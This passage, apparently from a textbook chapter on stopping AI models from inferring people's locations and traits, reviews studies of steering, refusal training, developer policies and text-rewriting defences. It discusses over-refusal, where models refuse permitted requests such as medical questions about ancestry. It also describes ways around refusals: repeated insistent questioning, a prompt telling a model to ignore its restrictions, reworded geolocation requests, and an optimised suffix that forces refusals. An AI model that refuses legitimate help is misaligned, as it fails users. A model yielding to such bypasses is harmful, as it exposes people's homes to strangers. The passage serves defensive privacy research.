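Route-and-steer chose the right level more often than the privacy prompt or constant steering on every model. Those two methods mostly made all answers vaguer, which protected some living rooms but made the answers for some towers too vague. Route-and-steer gave fewer answers that were too specific and fewer that were too vague on three of the models.

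Fine-tuning worked better than route-and-steer on Qwen3.5 and Llama. Its advantage on those models was largest for the photographs that most needed protection, where it led to a location being named about half as often. Route-and-steer was clearly better on InstructBLIP, but its lead on Qwen2.5-VL was only six or seven photographs and could be noise. No method was reliable enough for someone worried about their address. Even in the best result in the last column, the model named at least a country for more than a quarter of the photographs whose location it should have withheld.

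The judge checked only how specific an answer was, not whether it was correct, so a confidently wrong address counts as too specific. That is reasonable for assessing a model's caution, but the figures don't measure how many people's locations the models would have revealed.

To measure general ability, Chen and colleagues gave the models three tests that have nothing to do with privacy. VQAv2 asks simple questions about photographs, TextVQA asks about text in images, and MMMU asks college-level questions. The scores for two of the models show how much the damage can vary:

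| Method | Qwen3.5: VQAv2 | Qwen3.5: TextVQA | Qwen3.5: MMMU | InstructBLIP: VQAv2 | InstructBLIP: TextVQA | InstructBLIP: MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.4 | 81.6 | 45.2 | 75.6 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| Privacy prompt | 80.5 | 79.6 | 50.0 | 8.6 | 10.7 | 24.8 |
| Constant steering | 80.7 | 82.2 | 44.8 | 76.1 | 32.6 | 31.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.1 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 43.9 | 23.6 | 26.7 |
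| Route-and-steer | 80.4 | 80.8 | 43.8 | 75.0 | 29.2 | 27.1 |

On Qwen3.5, none of the methods did much harm. On InstructBLIP, the privacy prompt ruined the model's answers to ordinary questions and fine-tuning did serious damage, while route-and-steer did little harm. Its largest loss was 4.3 points on InstructBLIP's MMMU score, about nine of the 210 questions. It lost less than 3 points in each of the other 11 combinations of model and test.

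### Where route-and-steer goes wrong

The router chose the right level only 61.5% of the time on average, but this was still much better than the 44.9% achieved by asking the models to choose a level themselves.

To see how much these mistakes mattered, Chen and colleagues gave the steering step the correct level for every photograph. The share of answers with the right level of detail rose to between 65% and 74%, so the vectors also caused errors. Llama still named a location for 44% of the photographs labelled A, even though the method now pushed all of those answers towards saying less.

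They also kept the router but replaced the vectors with a sentence in the prompt, such as an instruction not to name a country, city or exact place. On three of the four models, steering chose the right level more often than these instructions did. On Qwen3.5, the instructions did better, with 65.4% of answers at the right level compared with 58.5% for steering. The instructions also reduced the share of withheld locations that the model named from 54.2% to 33.7%. Qwen3.5 is the newest model and probably the best at following instructions, so steering's advantage over instructions may not last.

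Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on DoxBench, another collection of photographs, after refitting the router and vectors to it. Route-and-steer raised the share of answers at the right level on all four models, from 14–35% to 30–44%. However, the right response to 65 of the 101 test photographs was to give no location, so a model that refused every request would have been right 64% of the time.

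### Asking again

Route-and-steer controls what a model discloses and isn't designed to stop it from working out the location. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a probe could still read the location from the steered activations, but their tests with more persistent users suggest that the models could still infer it.

In one test, they asked about each photograph up to four times, requesting a country and then an exact place if the previous answer had been vague. With route-and-steer, the share of overly specific answers from Qwen2.5-VL rose from 16.9% to 56.4%. With no intervention it rose only from 23.0% to 30.9%, so the steered model ended up less discreet than the unsteered one. Only 60.5% of the photographs called for an answer less specific than an exact place, which means the steered model was too specific on about 93% of the photographs where it could have been.

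The likely reason is that the router reads the last token of the prompt, which reflects the wording of the question as well as the photograph. A request for an exact place may push the score towards C, and the method then adds the vector for more detail. On Qwen3.5, a prompt that told the model to ignore its restrictions had an even stronger effect, and the steered model gave too much detail for every photograph that called for restraint. Some of these answers may have been wrong guesses, but steering did not stop the model from giving them.

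InstructBLIP instead gave fewer overly specific answers under pressure than before. Refitting the router with examples of the insistent prompts also helped on some models. On Qwen2.5-VL, it cut the rate from 56.4% to 33.3%. On InstructBLIP, however, it reduced the share of ordinary questions answered at the right level from 54.1% to 40.5%. The researchers also tested the new router on the same prompts it had already seen, and real users could word their requests in many other ways.

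### Side effects on 67 behaviours

General-ability tests would miss many changes that matter to users. A steered model might answer questions about images as well as before but become ruder or more long-winded. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes across 67 behaviours, including empathy, asking for clarification, giving examples and refusing risky requests.

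The researchers made a steering vector for each of 67 behaviours from about 50 pairs of prompts and tested it on Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed their intended behaviour. The researchers added each of these at five strengths, all weak enough to keep the text coherent, while the model answered 96 prompts. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. This produced a matrix for each model, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured behaviour.

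Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, but some were much larger. On Gemma 3 4B, a vector for explaining the policy behind a refusal raised the score for initiative (volunteering suggestions nobody asked for) by 1.09 points. In a smaller check, random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the model alone doesn't explain the side effects.

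Many vectors made the model either more elaborate, with more examples and suggestions, or terser. This pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Steering a model to withhold personal details might therefore also make its answers to unrelated questions shorter or longer.

### Forecasting the side effects

Comparing two vectors' directions can't predict their side effects in general, although it is a common shortcut based on the assumption that similar vectors have similar effects. The similarity between *A* and *B* is a single value, but the side effects often depend on which of the two is used to steer the model. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like this.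 The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

Ong and colleagues' alternative needs only ordinary, unsteered text. They trained a probe *r* to read each behaviour from a later layer, and a matrix *W* to predict the activations in that layer from those in the layer where the vector goes in. The forecast effect of steering behaviour *i* on behaviour *j* is

*r*<sub>j</sub>·(*Wv*<sub>i</sub>)

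*W* estimates the steering vector's effect a few layers later, and the probe estimates how much of that effect will appear as behaviour *j*. A positive number predicts an increase in the behaviour, and a negative number predicts a decrease.

Among the tenth of effects that the method forecast to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. Plain similarity, the old shortcut, was right 66% to 75% of the time on the same kind of test, and its difference from the new method was not statistically significant on any model. The new method was better at ranking the side effects, but its rankings had a correlation of only 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured ones. It also covers behaviours for which nobody has a working vector.

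The forecast was also worse at finding the largest effects than a list of the behaviours that change most regardless of what is steered. But making that list requires many steering experiments, which the forecast is meant to avoid. A developer could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but would still have to run the tests.

The scores are somewhat uncertain. A second model's scores largely matched the first's, but when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the scores, the ratings matched them closely enough to meet the team's standard for only four behaviours.

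### Effects on refusals

Li and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and found that steering vectors for traits that seem unrelated to safety, such as openness, can change how often a model refuses harmful requests. Some vectors reduced refusals and others increased them. The changes were modest for plainly worded requests and larger for requests that used simple tricks to get around refusals.

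Li and colleagues traced these changes to a refusal direction, which they found by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. In five of the six models, a vector's overlap with this direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect under one of the tricks. The model refused more when a vector pointed along the refusal direction and less when it pointed away. The smallest model showed no such relationship. The researchers also examined two vectors on harmless requests and found the same pattern, so a vector that made a model safer could also make it refuse ordinary questions.

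Li and colleagues then removed the overlap from each vector before adding it. This reduced the effect on harmful requests by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, which is surprisingly little if the overlap explains nearly all the variation. They suggest that refusal may involve several directions, or that later layers may recreate the removed part. Either way, the overlap with this single direction seems to be mostly a sign of the problem and only partly its cause.

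Ong and colleagues, however, tested about 50 vectors per model and found that overlap with the refusal direction did not predict a vector's effect on refusals. Their data rule out even a moderate correlation in the expected direction. The two studies tested different things. Li and colleagues used far fewer vectors, generally stronger steering and clearly harmful requests, and they chose the refusal direction that controlled refusals best. Ong and colleagues used weak steering and scored how strictly the model treated a mixture of mostly harmless prompts. A large overlap may therefore be a useful warning when steering is strong, but a small overlap isn't evidence that a vector is safe, so developers should measure refusals directly.

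This matters for suppression because declining to name someone's home town is a kind of refusal. A vector that encourages declining probably overlaps with the refusal direction and might make the model refuse harmless questions. Chen and colleagues' vector for more detailed answers could have the opposite effect and weaken refusals of harmful requests. They measured general ability but not refusals, so we don't know whether either effect occurred.

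### When prompting has fewer side effects

Given steering's many side effects, a developer might consider using a prompt instead. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method was meant to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, whatever the question. They tested most methods on 500 concepts.

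GPT-4o-mini scored how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The researchers measured side effects with eleven other scores, covering fluency, relevance, knowledge, reasoning, social bias, truthfulness and refusals, and averaged the losses. No activation-editing method made answers express the concept more strongly than the better of the two prompts did without also doing more damage.

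These results for Gemma 2 2B come from a smaller test on 50 concepts. The first three columns show changes on scales from 0 to 2, and the last shows how much of each method's overall benefit remained when the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Benefit kept in other languages |
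|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Fixed prompt with the concept filled in | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of extra weights | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR, a learned vector at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

The last row shows the simple kind of steering vector described at the start of this section. It had the weakest effect, harmed fluency the most and kept the least of its benefit in other languages. A-PSR had the strongest effect of all the methods, including the prompt, but its answers strayed much further from the question. A developer who needed a very strong effect and could accept that damage might still choose A-PSR.

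The comparison could depend on how much weight each side effect gets, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. When all combinations were equally likely, more than 99.8% of the trials had no other method that beat the prompt on both effect and damage. When they put nearly all the weight on a few side effects, this was still true in 89% of trials for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

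### Why the studies disagree about prompts

This seems to contradict the hiring experiments, in which editing activations removed gaps that instructions had not removed. It also seems to contradict the results for three of the four models in the location study. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different tasks the studies gave the models.

A model can easily follow an instruction to mention a concept, because it only has to write the relevant words. An instruction to ignore a name when scoring a résumé is much harder, because the model has no access to the score it would have given under another name. Location disclosure falls in between, because a model can easily follow an instruction not to name a city but must first determine whether the photograph calls for that instruction. This fits the results on Qwen3.5, where a general privacy policy hardly helped, but a specific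 instruction worked better than steering once the router had made that decision.

The studies also differed in the prompts they used for comparison. Yang and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write a separate prompt for each concept, whereas Chen and colleagues used one fixed policy for every photograph. The hiring experiments tested editing combined with instructions, so they show that editing adds to the effect of a prompt, but not that it can replace one.

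Finally, Yang and colleagues tested for damage much more thoroughly than the other two studies. Karvonen and Marks checked acceptance rates and one test of general knowledge, and Chen and colleagues used three tests of image understanding. Neither study measured fluency, truthfulness or refusals of harmful requests, and internal methods might look less attractive if they had. But the edit used in hiring is gentler than most steering, since it moves an activation only as far as the neutral point. Nobody seems to have tested that edit as broadly as Yang and colleagues tested steering, so it isn't clear how much of the damage they found would also occur with it.

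## Training a model to refuse the inference

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of good answers, and these models often withheld locations better than steered ones. Developers have long used similar training to make chatbots decline dangerous requests, and some now use it to make them decline to guess things about people. The training changes the model's weights, so the developer doesn't have to repeat an instruction in every prompt or edit activations while the model runs.

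### Teaching a model when to decline

The developer collects requests for the inference and writes the answer the model should give to each. A model trained only on these would probably start declining anything similar, so the developer adds harmless requests that resemble them. For the commuter in Melbourne, the examples might include these:

| Request | Desired answer |
|---|---|
| Where does the writer of this comment live? (The comment mentions a hook turn.) | Decline to guess |
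| Where does the writer of this comment live? (The comment includes "here in Leeds".) | Leeds |
| Which city is known for hook turns? | Melbourne |
| How do I make a hook turn in a hire car? | Explain the manoeuvre |
| Translate this comment into French. (The comment mentions a hook turn.) | Translate it |

The writer in Leeds states where they live, so the model has nothing to infer. The translation request contains the same comment as the first request but doesn't ask for a guess. A model that learned to decline every request containing "hook turn" would get the last three wrong.

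The developer can then train the model by imitation, adjusting the weights to make each desired answer more probable. If *x* is the request and *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the tokens of the desired answer, training minimises

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>)

This is the same objective that taught the model to predict text in the first place, applied to answers that the developer chose.

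Another option is to train on preferences. The developer supplies a better answer, *y*<sub>+</sub>, and a worse one, *y*<sub>−</sub>, for each request. A common version, direct preference optimisation, minimises

*L* = −log *σ*(*β*[log(*p*(*y*<sub>+</sub>|*x*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>+</sub>|*x*)) − log(*p*(*y*<sub>−</sub>|*x*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>−</sub>|*x*))])

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the answer's probability before this training, *β* is a constant the developer sets, and *σ* converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of declining to guess and halves the probability of "Melbourne", the loss falls to about 0.41 (with *β* = 0.5). For the question about the hire car, a refusal would be the worse answer, so the same formula discourages needless refusals.

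Both formulas depend only on the probabilities of answers and don't directly constrain the activations, so training can succeed while the activation at "hook turn" still carries information about Melbourne. Some of that information must remain for the model to answer which city is known for hook turns. When Takashiro and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reply "forgot", the right answer sometimes still appeared in its intermediate layers.

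The training also may not change how the model behaves on other tasks. If none of the examples involve scoring a résumé, the model isn't trained to give the accountant from Spelman the same score as an otherwise identical applicant. A developer could also train the model to score such pairs of résumés alike, but that would be training for equal decisions, and it would need its own data and tests.

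### Guesses about a speaker's voice

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) documents an early use of refusal training for inferences about people. GPT-4o processes speech directly instead of reading a transcript, so it could respond to how someone sounds as well as what they say. Before and during the release, OpenAI had more than 100 outside testers look for problems, including guesses about sensitive traits.

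OpenAI called these guesses "ungrounded inference" if the audio alone couldn't support them, as with guesses about a speaker's race, occupation, religious beliefs, personality, intelligence, sexual preference or criminal history. It called guesses that the audio could plausibly support, such as accent or nationality, "sensitive trait attribution". It trained GPT-4o to refuse to make ungrounded inferences and to hedge its answers about the other traits. For example, the model should refuse to say how intelligent a speaker is, but if asked about the speaker's accent, it should answer that, based on the audio, the speaker sounds British.

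An early version of GPT-4o responded correctly 60% of the time, and the released version 84%. Because this figure combines refusals with hedged answers, we can't tell whether the remaining 16% were mostly unsupported guesses or mostly refusals to describe an accent. An unsupported guess about someone's criminal history could do real harm, while a refusal to describe an accent is usually just annoying.

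For the related task of identifying a speaker by voice, OpenAI reported the two kinds of error separately. The model was supposed to refuse to name a celebrity saying a random sentence. But it was allowed to name a speaker if the recording itself made clear who was talking, and to identify the source of a famous quotation, such as Abraham Lincoln for "four score and seven years ago", no matter who said it.

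| Speaker identification | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when it should | 83% | 98% |
| Complied when it should | 70% | 83% |

Both figures improved, so a model can learn to refuse more of the requests it should refuse without refusing more of those it should answer. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of this training, so other changes between the two versions may have contributed.

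The released version still got about one in six permitted requests wrong. Suppose it received 1,000 requests to identify a speaker and should refuse 100 of them. At these rates, it would correctly refuse 98 and fail on about 153 of the other 900. Needless refusals can outnumber correct ones even when the model refuses nearly every request it should, because most requests are harmless.

The categories don't fit the commuter's problem well, though. OpenAI applies its strictest treatment to guesses that the evidence can't support, but GPT-4's guess about the commuter was dangerous because it was well supported. Under the same policy for text, a model would presumably reply that the writer *probably* lives in Melbourne, which is more honest than stating it as fact but hardly protects the writer's privacy.

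A permitted answer can also reveal a forbidden one. Accent is correlated with ethnicity and sometimes with religion, so someone who learns a speaker's accent can often guess these too. Training the model to refuse questions about ethnicity and religion won't prevent this kind of guessing, called imputation, as long as the model still answers questions about accent.

### Guesses about a person in a photograph

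OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before answering, to refuse to identify people from photographs and to refuse ungrounded inferences. Its April system card (OpenAI, 2025) gives examples of requests for such inferences, including asking which person in an image "is more dangerous" or what job a woman does, when the image gives no good evidence.

The system card gives the share of requests that each model handled correctly, with an older model, o1, for comparison. The adversarial requests were harder ones:

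| Test | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a person, ordinary requests | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Identifying a person, adversarial requests | 77% | 95% | 88% |
| Ungrounded inference, ordinary requests | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial requests | 82% | 92% | 81% |

All three models did well on ordinary requests. On adversarial requests, o3 was clearly better than o1 at refusing to make ungrounded inferences, but the smaller o4-mini was no better than o1.

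OpenAI also ran two tests that show a good refusal rate can be a poor guide to a model's other behaviour. The first was BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. Some of the questions are ambiguous, and the model should recognise that the text doesn't contain enough information to answer them. o1 got 96% of the ambiguous questions right, o3 got 94% and o4-mini got 82%. When o3 and o4-mini chose an answer anyway, it matched a stereotype about three-quarters of the time, compared with 95% for o1. So o3 was better than o1 at declining to guess about photographs, but not at declining to guess in BBQ.

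In the second test, the user gave a name more common among men or among women, such as Brian or Ashley, and made a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o rated whether the answers to the two kinds of name differed in a way that reflected a harmful stereotype. This is close to a test of whether the model uses the inference, since the request doesn't ask for the user's gender. OpenAI measured the remaining bias at 0.006 for o3, 0.007 for o4-mini and 0.004 for o1, and regards these scores as about equal. The models differ in too many ways to say how refusal training affected the scores. But o3 had become better at refusing ungrounded inferences without becoming less sensitive to users' names, as we would expect if the training affects only the behaviour in its examples.

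Refusals can also depend on the language of the request. In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50 models that accept images, asking questions in English and Chinese about photographs and documents that included the records of 40 invented people. They found that the models' protections were inconsistent across languages, kinds of attribute and levels of sensitivity. GPT-5 scored 0.43 out of 1 in English and 0.61 in Chinese at recognising direct identifiers, such as names and faces. The benchmark counts refusals as failures, so GPT-5 may have refused more often in English, or it may just have been better at the task in Chinese. A developer who writes all the training examples in English should at least check whether the model also refuses in other languages.

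### What developers' rules cover

Developers also publish rules for their customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using its services to evaluate or classify individuals by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, and give "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example. An employer who asked for the accountant's race would probably be breaking this rule. OpenAI also forbids automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review.

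Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a narrower ban on sorting people by traits such as race or religion, which applies only to inferences from biometric data. The EU AI Act's ban has the same limit, and OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* also lists that ban for its customers. Anthropic's ban therefore doesn't cover guessing such a trait from a person's college. However, Anthropic separately bans discriminatory practices. It also requires that a qualified person review any recommendation about screening or ranking job candidates, and that the candidates be told clearly that AI played a part.

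A different part of Anthropic's policy is more relevant to the commuter. It forbids identifying or locating someone from anonymous or pseudonymous activity in order to harass, intimidate or surveil them. That covers a stalker who wants to know where the commuter lives, but it may not cover someone who is just curious, even though the model would give both the same answer.

These rules apply to people, and a company can enforce them by monitoring how customers use its models and suspending accounts. They don't change the model's weights, so an employer who ignores them may still get an accurate guess unless the developer has also trained the model to decline.

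OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instead describes how the models themselves should behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model must refuse requests for someone's private or sensitive details, even when these can be found online. Whether a detail counts as private depends partly on context. If a user asks for the phone number of Toronto's mayor, the model should give the office number but not the mayor's personal mobile number. OpenAI also labels refusing to give the office number a violation.

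Another of OpenAI's examples comes closer to inference. A user asks for the email addresses, home addresses and other details of everyone who works at a company called Acme. In one answer marked as a violation, the model proposes to collect employees' names, construct likely email addresses from them, and see which messages bounce. The model would be working out a private fact from public ones rather than looking it up.

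The Model Spec also lets models transform or classify material that a user has supplied, even if they would otherwise have to withhold it. This exception presumably doesn't cover guessing where a comment's author lives, even though the guess could be called a classification of the comment. The exception allows the model to output only material drawn from what the user provided, and the commuter never wrote "Melbourne".

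According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI revised the document in August 2026 and, among other changes, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This could matter when a request treats a guess as a fact. For example, if an employer asks how to make a job offer appeal to an applicant "since she's obviously religious", the model could accept the guess without stating it.

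### Refusals that describe the cues

Even a correct refusal can give away much of the answer. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (September 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues reported how GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 responded when asked where a photograph was taken. They worded the request in three ways, asking for GPS coordinates, for a full address, or for a full address while guiding the model through the reasoning.

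Both models refused many of these requests, but more than 94% of the refusals described the visual cues to the location in detail and withheld only the final answer. The models also averaged over 1,000 tokens of reasoning per refusal. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training suppressed the disclosure of locations but not the geographic reasoning behind it. The number of tokens is weak evidence for this, since a model can reason at length about whether to refuse. The descriptions are better evidence, because they show that the models had picked out the details that would help to locate the photograph.

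Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a junction, and the model replies that it can't identify the location but calls the tram tracks and the sign about hook turns distinctive. A reader with a search engine could find the city in seconds. Other cues, such as a style of roof or a type of tree, might only narrow the location to a region. The 94% figure counts descriptions of cues and doesn't measure how often a reader could work out the location from them.

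A developer could measure this as in *InferPriv*, by giving only the refusal to a second model and asking it to guess. The refusals in the training data would also have to leave out the cues, which makes them less informative for honest users, who might want to know why the model declined or which details of their own photograph are revealing. Someone about to post a picture of their living room would benefit from a description of those details, even though a stranger shouldn't get it.

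Compliance also depended on how the request was worded. Claude Opus 4.5 complied with 29% of the explicit requests for GPS coordinates, and with more of the indirect ones, such as those that asked for an address and guided its reasoning. An address reveals as much as coordinates do, so a model that refused because of the privacy risk would treat both requests alike. Perhaps the training examples contained more requests that resembled the explicit one. More varied examples might close that gap, but they can't cover every way of asking where someone lives, so determined adversaries can still get around refusals of this kind.

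### When the attribute matters

A model that declines too readily can also do harm. Suppose a woman writes that her mother, who grew up in a village in Cyprus, has had mild anaemia for years and that iron tablets haven't helped. She asks what her mother should discuss with the doctor. Thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, is unusually common among people of Cypriot descent, and doctors can mistake its mild form for a lack of iron. A good answer would suggest asking about a test for it.

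To give that answer, the model has to infer the mother's likely ancestry from where she grew up. A model trained never to guess anyone's ethnicity might instead recommend more iron, or tell the woman that it can't make assumptions about her mother's background. Neither response usefully protects anyone's privacy, since the woman knows where her family comes from and mentioned it hoping for better advice.

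Hedging works well here. The model can explain that the condition is more common in families from Cyprus and that a blood test would settle the question, without stating the mother's ethnicity. This case is different from the questions on which GPT-5 almost always abstained, which revealed nothing about their writers and gave the model no reason to infer anything about them.

The same inference would be unwelcome if an employer asked where a job applicant's family came from. The two cases differ in who is asking, about whom, and why. A model often can't verify any of this, and an employer could pretend to be the applicant's daughter. But the developer can include both kinds of request in the training data, so that the model learns to decline the employer's question and still help the daughter.

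A developer who measures only unsafe answers can easily miss over-refusal. The o3 and o4-mini system card reports a test of image-generation refusals on prompts that people had designed to be difficult. With OpenAI's usual filters and GPT-4o deciding what to refuse, 96% of the results were safe, and the system avoided needless refusals 86% of the time. With o3 deciding instead, 98% were safe, but the system avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time. The test did not involve inferring people's attributes, but the same trade-off is likely wherever harmful and harmless requests look alike.

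Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to refusal. In the location study, it made one of the four models much worse at answering ordinary questions about images. Medical questions deserve particular attention in tests for this damage, because a missing detail in the advice is much harder to notice than a refusal.

### Changing the text instead of the model

The commuter can't retrain anyone's model and can't know which model a stranger might use. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* that developers can't remove a model's ability to make inferences without making it less useful, so users often have to protect themselves. Their method changes the text before its author posts it.

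Their method, TRACE-RPS, has two parts. TRACE rewrites the text to remove cues:

1. A small model reads the text along with a question about the author, such as where they live. The method records which words the model gives the most weight to just before it answers. (These weights are called attention.)
2. A second model guesses the attribute and explains step by step how it reached the guess.
3. Using the list of words and the explanation, a model rewrites the passages that gave the attribute away.
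4. The process repeats on the new version.

For the commuter, the list would probably include "hook turn", and the rewritten comment might complain about "an awkward right turn" instead.

RPS leaves the author's words alone and adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end. The suffix is meant to make a model decline when someone asks it about the author. The method searches for a suffix *s* with a high value of

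*J*(*s*) = log *p*("I") + *β* log *p*("apologize" or "cannot" | "I")

The first term rewards suffixes that make the model begin its answer with "I", and the second rewards those that make the next word begin a refusal. The search swaps tokens at random and keeps changes that improve the score. It needs the model's next-token probabilities, which closed models often don't provide, so Yan and colleagues used RPS only on open models.

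Four open models correctly guessed the authors' attributes 50% to 57% of the time on a set of synthetic comments. TRACE-RPS reduced their accuracy to below 3% on these comments, and from between 41% and 55% to below 5% on SynthPAI's fictional profiles. The protection was much weaker for closed models, which got only the rewriting. GPT-4o's accuracy on the synthetic comments fell from 71% to 27% or 28%, depending on which model did the rewriting. In one of these comparisons, an earlier rewriting method did slightly better than TRACE, reducing accuracy to just under 26%.

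The figures below 5% count a refusal as a wrong answer, but an attacker whose model refuses can still guess at random. When Yan and colleagues allowed for these guesses, the success rate after TRACE-RPS was about 13% to 16%, still far below 50%.

The difference matters most for attributes with few possible values. These are the accuracies for Llama 2 13B on some of the attributes:

| Attribute | No defence | Rewriting only (TRACE) | Suffix only (RPS) |
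|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 83.8% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Location | 73.6% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Occupation | 51.1% | 17.0% | 0% |
| Gender | 79.3% | 52.8% | 0% |
| Income | 51.3% | 41.3% | 3.6% |

For gender, rewriting the text protected its author about as well as the suffix did, even though the suffix's result looks much better. Accuracy after rewriting was 52.8%, and an attacker who gets a refusal can still guess "male" or "female" at random and be right half the time. Income is a more convincing case for the suffix, because rewriting lowered accuracy by only 10 points.

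The suffix didn't work reliably on Qwen 2.5 7B, which tended to follow the attacker's instructions and name an attribute even after it had started to refuse. For this model, Yan and colleagues searched for suffixes that led it to name a wrong attribute instead. Its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 10.3%, and to about 5% when they also rewrote the text. But misdirection is risky for an attribute with two possible values. If a suffix almost always turned "female" into "male", an attacker who knew about the method could reverse every answer.

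TRACE-RPS does not change the model's weights, so the model keeps all its knowledge and can still explain to a visitor how to make a hook turn. It would also still infer that the next person who complains about a hook turn is in Melbourne. TRACE-RPS protects only the text it is applied to, so users have to apply it again to every comment they post.

Once the commuter has replaced "hook turn", the cue is gone for every reader, including people and future models. The suffix leaves the original cues in the comment, so it helps only while it stays attached and only against models that respond to it. One suffix that Yan and colleagues fitted to three Llama models also worked on two newer Llama models, holding accuracy to 0% and 7%, but a model from another family might ignore it.

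Neither part would help the accountant much, because her college is also a qualification, and a suffix that made the employer's software decline to answer could lose her the interview.

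## Checking that the inference is gone

The claim that a model "no longer infers where people live" could mean that the model doesn't state the location, doesn't use it, or doesn't represent it, and each of these needs a different test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't state the attribute | Ask for it many times, directly and indirectly, and see whether a second model can guess it from the answers |
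| The model doesn't use the attribute | Change only the cue and compare the decisions |
| The model doesn't represent the attribute | Train new probes on the activations |

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues use "expression" for what a model's outputs or activations contain and "reliance" for what it bases its decisions on. They point out that an outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender but not whether the model's score depends on it. Questioning the model doesn't settle this either, because its reasoning may leave out the real cause, as Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning did when it made loan decisions.

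Gemma's mortgage approvals showed that a model can pass a paired test and still represent the attribute. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which researchers edited a model to stop it from producing a memorised secret. A probe still scored a perfect 1.000 on the edited model, and one step of further training on the secret made the model produce it again.

A failed probe doesn't prove the other two claims, since a different probe might succeed, and the model could penalise "Spelman" without representing race. For some methods, removing the representation is also the wrong goal. Fel and colleagues note that a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it. Similarly, a model has to tell two kinds of comment apart if it is to repeat a home town that a writer has stated but decline to guess where the commuter lives.

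### A definition of completeness

Suppression is complete in a model's outputs if any two inputs that differ only in the cue produce the same distribution of answers. The definition uses a distribution because chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same résumé may get a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next.

Comparing a model's outputs before and after replacing a cue makes sense only for tasks in which the cue shouldn't matter. If we replace "hook turn" in the commuter's comment with "awkward right turn", the model's answers about where the writer lives should stay the same, but its French translations of the two comments should differ.

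A standard measure of the difference between two distributions *P* and *Q* is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|

The sum runs over every possible answer *y*. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the two inputs never produce the same answer.

This distance limits what an observer can learn. Suppose someone sees one answer and has to guess which of two equally likely inputs produced it. The best strategy is to choose the input that makes the answer more probable, and the chance of being right is

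½ Σ max(*P*(*y*), *Q*(*y*)) = ½ + ½ TV

The two sides are equal because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them.

Suppose the accountant's résumé gets a 7 on 60% of runs under one first name and on 50% of runs under another, and a 6 the rest of the time. The distance is 0.1, so an observer who sees one score can identify the name at most 55% of the time. But one who sees 100 independent scores for the same résumé could be right about 84% of the time.

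Nobody can measure this distance over all inputs. Even for a single input, a 20-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10<sup>100</sup> possible forms. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) explain in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that in practice we can learn about such a distribution only by sampling from it. A yes-or-no decision is easier to measure, because a developer with access to the model can read the two probabilities directly. But there are still too many possible résumés, job descriptions, instructions and conversations to test, and the largest difference may come from one that nobody tried.

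Sampling can more easily show that suppression is incomplete than that it is complete. If a classifier is right 60% of the time about which version of the input produced an answer, the average distance must be at least 0.2. If it is right only half the time, the distance may be zero, or the classifier may have missed a difference.

### How many questions to ask

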